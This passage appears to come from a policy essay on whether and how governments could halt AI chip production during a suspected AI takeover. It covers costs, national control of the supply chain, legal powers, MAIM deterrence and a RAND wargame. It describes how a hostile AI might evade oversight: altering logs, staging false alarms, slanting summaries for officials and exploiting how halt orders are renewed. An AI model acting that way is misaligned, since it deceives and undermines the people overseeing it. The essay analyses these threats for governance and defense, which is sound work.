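| 10 percentage points | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1 point | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1 point | No chance is high enough | 40% |
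| None | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

A halt that would make almost no difference is not worth its cost, even if governments are certain that a takeover is under way. A halt could easily have that little effect, because the AI may already have enough chips and a halt takes months to matter much. The value of r must also exclude anything that cheaper measures, such as cutting the power, would achieve.

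The same rule applies to the choice between halting production of AI chips and halting production of all chips. In this example, the wider halt would cost an extra 8 percent of a year's output, so it would have to achieve enough more to justify that. It might if the AI could run on ordinary graphics cards, or were building the robots it needed to survive without people. Otherwise, halting only AI chips is the better choice.

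False alarms make the rule hard to follow. If governments acted whenever they saw a 2 percent chance of a takeover, they would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Fifty halts would cost five years of world output, and the one justified halt would avert an expected loss of the same size if r = 10 points. But no public would put up with fifty halts. After one or two false alarms, governments would struggle to act on a better-founded warning, and a hostile AI might stage false alarms for that reason.

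A halt could also raise the risk of nuclear war, either through the resulting depression or through a dispute over who had to close their fabs. If it raised the chance of a war as damaging as an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points, the threshold for p × r would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

The value of L is even more debatable. Fifty years of output is about $5,500 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and ignoring growth, all future output is worth only about 20 years of current output. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $2 million puts the loss at about 145 years of output. Counting future generations could make L so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of helping would justify any halt. The same reasoning would equally justify keeping the fabs open in case people needed the chips to defend themselves. Output may also be the wrong measure, since an AI that ruled over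 living people might keep the economy growing.

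## Who would have to agree, and on what evidence

A government that decides a halt is justified can enforce it only at plants within its reach. No country has every step of AI chipmaking within its borders, and the countries involved control very different shares of the process.

| Country | Main companies | What it could still make if it alone refused to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC (processors and packaging), Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (servers) | Nearly all leading AI processors, until high-bandwidth memory ran out |
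| South Korea | SK Hynix (memory), Samsung (memory and some processors) | Over 80 percent of high-bandwidth memory and a small number of complete AI chips |
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (design), Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (chipmaking machines), Intel, Micron | Processors from Arizona and Texas, with too little memory and packaging to finish most of them |
| Netherlands | ASML (lithography machines) | Machines for any fab still running, but no AI chips |
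| Japan | Tokyo Electron (chipmaking machines), Shin-Etsu and JSR (materials) | Machines and materials, but hardly any AI chips |
| China | SMIC, Huawei | About 2 percent of the world's new AI computing power, at the output planned for 2026 |

Taiwan could stop most AI chip production by itself. If South Korea joined, at least four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory production would stop too. Fabs in Arizona and Texas could keep making processors, but they would have little memory to pair with them, because Micron makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Taiwan and South Korea are therefore the smallest group of countries that could stop nearly all production outside China.

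Among countries friendly to Taiwan, South Korea would cause the most difficulty if it refused to agree. Samsung makes processors and memory and also does packaging, so it could produce complete AI chips when almost no other company could. Its contract business is much smaller than TSMC's, and moving another company's design to its fabs would probably take a year or more, but its customers would pay very high prices for the chips.

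China has a strong reason to refuse a halt, even though refusing would preserve little production. Far more AI computing power has gone to the United States than to China, and a halt would freeze that gap. Other governments could let China keep making chips up to an agreed limit. At the output planned for 2026, this would allow about 2 percent of the growth that a halt is supposed to prevent, which might be acceptable if the suspected AI systems were running outside China.

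Taiwan would give up the most. Money could make up for part of the loss, since TSMC's entire 2025 revenue was only about 0.1 percent of world output. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could discourage attacks on each other's AI projects. In it, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. That suggests paying TSMC for each month its fabs stay idle, instead of buying it out at the start. But idle fabs would also give other countries less reason to defend Taiwan, and no payment would make up for that.

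### What the law allows

Governments already have strong powers over where chips and chipmaking machines go. American export law can even forbid foreign fabs to use American tools or software to make chips for a particular customer. When the United States applied this rule to Huawei in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking the company's orders at once and ended deliveries within four months. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers within days.

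The Netherlands requires a license to export advanced lithography machines outside the European Union, and Japan requires one for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both could refuse licenses for exports to Taiwan as well as to China. Taiwan and South Korea license exports of sensitive technology, and China controls exports of the rare earths that some chipmaking machines need.

Export controls do not cover a fab's sales within its own country, and American export law does not cover chips that TSMC sends to the United States. Export controls can also fail against a determined buyer. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor, Japan began to require individual licenses for three materials that South Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japanese companies. The chipmakers used their stockpiles and looked for other suppliers, Japan approved some shipments, and the fabs kept running.

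Emergency powers cover chip plants, but lawmakers mostly wrote them to keep factories open. President Truman seized American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president who ordered Intel to close its fabs would probably face the same objection. The Defense Production Act lets presidents put military orders first and direct scarce materials, but nobody has tested whether it would support a shutdown. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in foreign-owned property. That might cover TSMC's plant in Arizona, but only if the threat came largely from abroad. An AI in a Virginia data center might not qualify. Barnett and Scher list whether a president could halt AI development tomorrow among the questions researchers still need to answer.

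In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law on the availability of goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants within days, carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. A government can evidently take charge of a chipmaker very quickly, but it can face equally quick retaliation from another government.

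Taiwan's president can issue emergency decrees with the cabinet's approval, but they lapse unless the legislature ratifies them. South Korea's president can issue similar decrees on economic matters. When an earlier president declared martial law there in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours, so its members would probably examine any new emergency order closely. China's leaders would face far fewer legal obstacles at home.

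Existing law is therefore better suited to stopping deliveries than to stopping production. Officials could suspend export licenses and hold finished chips under guard while the fabs kept running. The installed stock would stop growing sooner than if governments closed only the fabs, because chips leaving the packaging lines over the following ten weeks would be held rather than installed. If the alarm proved false, the owners would have lost no wafers and could ship the chips. The United States would need a power other than export licensing to hold chips already inside its borders. The main weakness is that the guarded chips would pile up, and one deceived official could release them all.

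### Acting alone

Barnett and colleagues suggest that one state could impose a moratorium by itself. Taiwan is the most realistic candidate. The United States could deny TSMC American machines, parts and engineers, but the fabs would keep producing until they ran short. Persuading Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to cancel their orders might work faster. Those four companies buy most of what TSMC's AI lines produce, and they could cancel without any foreign government's agreement. Other buyers could take over some of the canceled capacity, but they would need chip designs that were ready to manufacture.

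China would accomplish much less by acting alone, since it makes few of the world's AI chips. Barnett and Scher, writing about prevention, think a halt within the United States could still be useful because its cost would show other governments that the US government took the danger seriously.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that cannot agree might threaten each other instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

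"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no major power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would hold back. This form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is meant to stop a project before anyone loses control, but a state might use the same methods if it believed that another had already lost control of its AI.

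The threats escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. Beyond those, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to understand these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, allowing inspections and developing off-switches that several states control together. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance.

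Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at large numbers of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this point comes very late and that ordinary progress leads up to it in small steps. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the plan assumes.

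Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no enemy has taken down the American power grid. However, a vague threat can work when the forbidden act is obvious. Everybody would notice if the grid went down, but AI research inside a rival's data center could go unnoticed.

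Analysts also disagree about whether sabotage would achieve enough. *Refining MAIM* describes several exercises in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful in itself, and that a rival would have to spend heavily on protection. They add that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. That is consistent with the recovery times for idled and destroyed fabs, but the AI already running would keep its chips.

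Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that, unlike in nuclear deterrence, the victim of sabotage may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling a project, so it does not depend on identifying a culprit or retaliating. But if states regularly sabotaged each other in secret, a government could easily mistake an AI's interference for a rival's.

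Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that MAIM's threat is credible or that it would keep the two sides stable. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM would make striking first routine. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies learned to keep out spies and hackers, missiles would be the only threat left.

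Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a frightened state might attack even if MAIM had never been proposed. But a public policy of attacking first would give each side more reason to fear the other.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make their AI industries harder to disable by spreading out and duplicating important facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more AI chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's. All three plans would make a production halt harder, because more governments would have to agree to it.

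*Refining MAIM* instead suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor. This would make MAIM much more like the Chip Production Moratorium, but backed by a threat. This is reasonable for prevention, but the AI would have crossed that line years before anyone suspected a takeover.

### Why striking fabs could start a war

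Fabs are few, large and impossible to move, so a government that cannot get them closed by agreement might consider attacking them. Mueller includes chip foundries among the possible targets of a preventive attack, which a state makes to weaken a rival before a threat develops. Such attacks are usually illegal. An air raid on a major power could not stay anonymous, and the victim would have strong reasons to retaliate. A covert attack might go untraced, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Nobody knows in advance how large an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

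In the same volume, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely coerce another over something vital, because the target could always threaten nuclear use. By the same reasoning, a state that tried to force China or the United States to close its fabs would risk nuclear war.

Taiwan is a particularly dangerous place for such an attack. The United States might take a Chinese strike on TSMC as the start of an invasion. An American strike would harm a partner and might tempt China to intervene. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) already predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In a real takeover, an attack could also lead the United States and China to fight each other when they most needed to cooperate against the AI.

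### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Even governments willing to cooperate would have to know what was attacking them. Smith and colleagues tested this in Robot Insurgency, a game they ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts, mostly from RAND and other research organizations, filled the rest.

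In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players received confirmation that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

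Players focused on who was responsible during the first turn because each answer called for a different response. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States would have struggled to mobilize against China and get its close cooperation at the same time.

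Players therefore settled on steps that would make sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favor more aggressive action.

A worldwide halt in chip production would not belong on that list. It would be slow to help against a rogue AI, and if China had launched the attack, the United States would be giving up new chips at the start of a war. Holding back finished chips for a few weeks comes closer to belonging there, because officials could release them once they knew more. The players wanted ways to shut down particular systems, trustworthy ways to communicate, backups for infrastructure and a back channel to China about rogue AI, but they did not ask for a plan to close fabs.

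The organizers told the players the truth after a week, which made the exercise easier than a real crisis, where a government might never receive such confirmation. The scenario also began with deaths and visible destruction, whereas an AI that gained power through ordinary business and politics might give officials no single event to investigate.

### Waiting for proof

Some numbers show how much evidence a government might need. Suppose that the chance of a takeover in a given year is 1 percent. A certain kind of warning would appear in 90 percent of real takeovers, but it also appears by mistake in 5 percent of ordinary years. After one such warning, the chance that a takeover is under way is

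(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise the chance to about 77 percent. By the earlier break-even figures, a 15 percent chance would be enough for halting only AI chips, if that cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, but not for halting all chips, which would need 20 percent.

A second warning adds much only if it is independent of the first. Two reports from different agencies may both rely on the same network logs, which a hostile AI could have altered. If a technician finds unlisted machines in a server room, that is better evidence because it is harder for an AI to fake. Governments should therefore look for a second source that does not depend on computers, even if it takes longer.

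If the installed stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, it would grow by only about 8 percent during a month spent waiting for a second source. Halting AI chip production for a month would cost roughly 0.2 percent of a year's world output if the damage accumulated evenly, but share prices would fall on the first day. If these were the only considerations, a government with one weak warning should probably investigate for a month while holding back chip deliveries.

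The more serious risk of waiting is that an AI could use the month to gain influence over the people who would order a halt. Warning signs also tend to get weaker as an AI gets better at hiding. Officials who wait for conclusive proof may get it only after it is too late to stop the AI.

### When AI advises the people deciding

By then, officials may be asking AI systems whether AI is a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people could lose control gradually, as they hand over decisions to automated systems that become indispensable. A hostile AI that summarized intelligence reports could play down the danger without lying, by leaving out a detail, giving more space to innocent explanations or recommending further study. Each choice would look like normal caution.

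Advice in favor of a halt could be just as suspect. Barnett and Scher suggest that a misaligned AI might use an off switch to shut down other AI activities. An AI that already had enough chips could also gain from a halt, because rival AI systems and the defenders would get no new ones. Officials therefore cannot judge whether an AI is trustworthy by its support for closing the fabs.

If AI systems ran hospitals, banks and air defenses, leaders might refuse to switch them off even if they suspected a takeover attempt. A halt to chip production would be easier to accept because those services would continue, but the AI would also keep its influence over its users.

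Governments could prepare by making sure that a few people get no advice from AI. They could have investigators who work from interviews and physical inspections, and telephone lines separate from the ordinary network. They could also require the final decision to be made at a meeting in person. These precautions would slow a government down, but a chip halt takes months to have much effect, so a day or two's delay for a meeting would hardly matter.

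### Agreements made beforehand

Most of these problems would be easier to solve before a crisis. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, proposes an international emergency system. Officials would watch for dangerous AI, an alarm would alert the authorities in different countries, and regulators would then stop the AI's development or withdraw it from use. The system would belong to a new multinational institution, the only one that could build the most advanced AI.

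Miotti wants a single country to start by setting up its own small monitoring team and direct lines to AI developers and computing providers. Every few months, the government would hold a drill. For example, it might work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes and time how long the shutdown takes. Under the original timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed a treaty within a year of the summit, but they didn't.

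The system Miotti describes would stop AI development and use, not chip production. Fabs would need a different kind of drill because even a momentary power dip can ruin their unfinished wafers, whereas users can manage without ChatGPT for a few minutes. A useful rehearsal would leave the fab running while officials check, for example, that the right people answer the phone, that each government recognizes the others' orders as genuine, and that customs officers can hold a day's shipments.

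A standing agreement would also have to specify what evidence triggers action. Barnett and Scher suggest an off switch with several levels, so that governments can respond without stopping everything. One credible warning might be enough to hold chip deliveries for 30 days, while idling fabs could require a second source and the consent of several governments. An automatic trigger would be faster, but a false signal could set it off, so it seems better to authorize named officials in advance to decide whether to act.

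The rule for ending a halt matters as much as the rule for starting one. If the order lapses after 30 days unless officials renew it, a hostile AI could end the halt just by delaying the renewal. An order that stays in force until officials cancel it could prolong a false alarm for months, because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. Using short orders to hold deliveries and longer ones to idle fabs would limit both problems, since delivery holds are likely to be mistaken more often.

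Chip tracking would make any of these agreements more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of advanced AI chips apply for a license naming each recipient, and that owners report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers to compare the chips with the records. Chips could also work out which country they are in from how long signals take to travel to known places. Officials would then know where the installed chips were when a crisis began, and could tell whether anyone had moved them since.

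A halt in chip production would remove some incentives for joining the agreement. Miotti proposes denying advanced hardware to countries that stay out, but this works only while members have hardware to sell. Payments, guarantees of Taiwan's security and access to existing data centers would have to replace that threat. Governments would need to settle those terms early, because a country with the only working fabs could demand far more in a crisis.

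### The politics in late 2026

American politics has moved toward restricting AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

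Those measures concern the development of AI, and American law cannot require a chip factory in Taiwan to close. They could still make a halt more likely by creating a department whose staff were responsible for noticing the danger.

Lawmakers also disagree with companies about how much proof the government should need. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Officials would struggle to meet that standard if they put the chance of a takeover at 15 percent and the AI might have altered their evidence.

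China's official warnings about losing control of AI have become stronger. On November 3, its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, as 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

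The essay suggests that an American official who called Beijing about an escaped AI would find people there who had considered the danger. But it does not commit China to closing a fab, and the Chinese government is still trying to expand its chip production. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A promise to warn each other about escaped AI would be a similarly modest step, and neither country would have to give up any chips.
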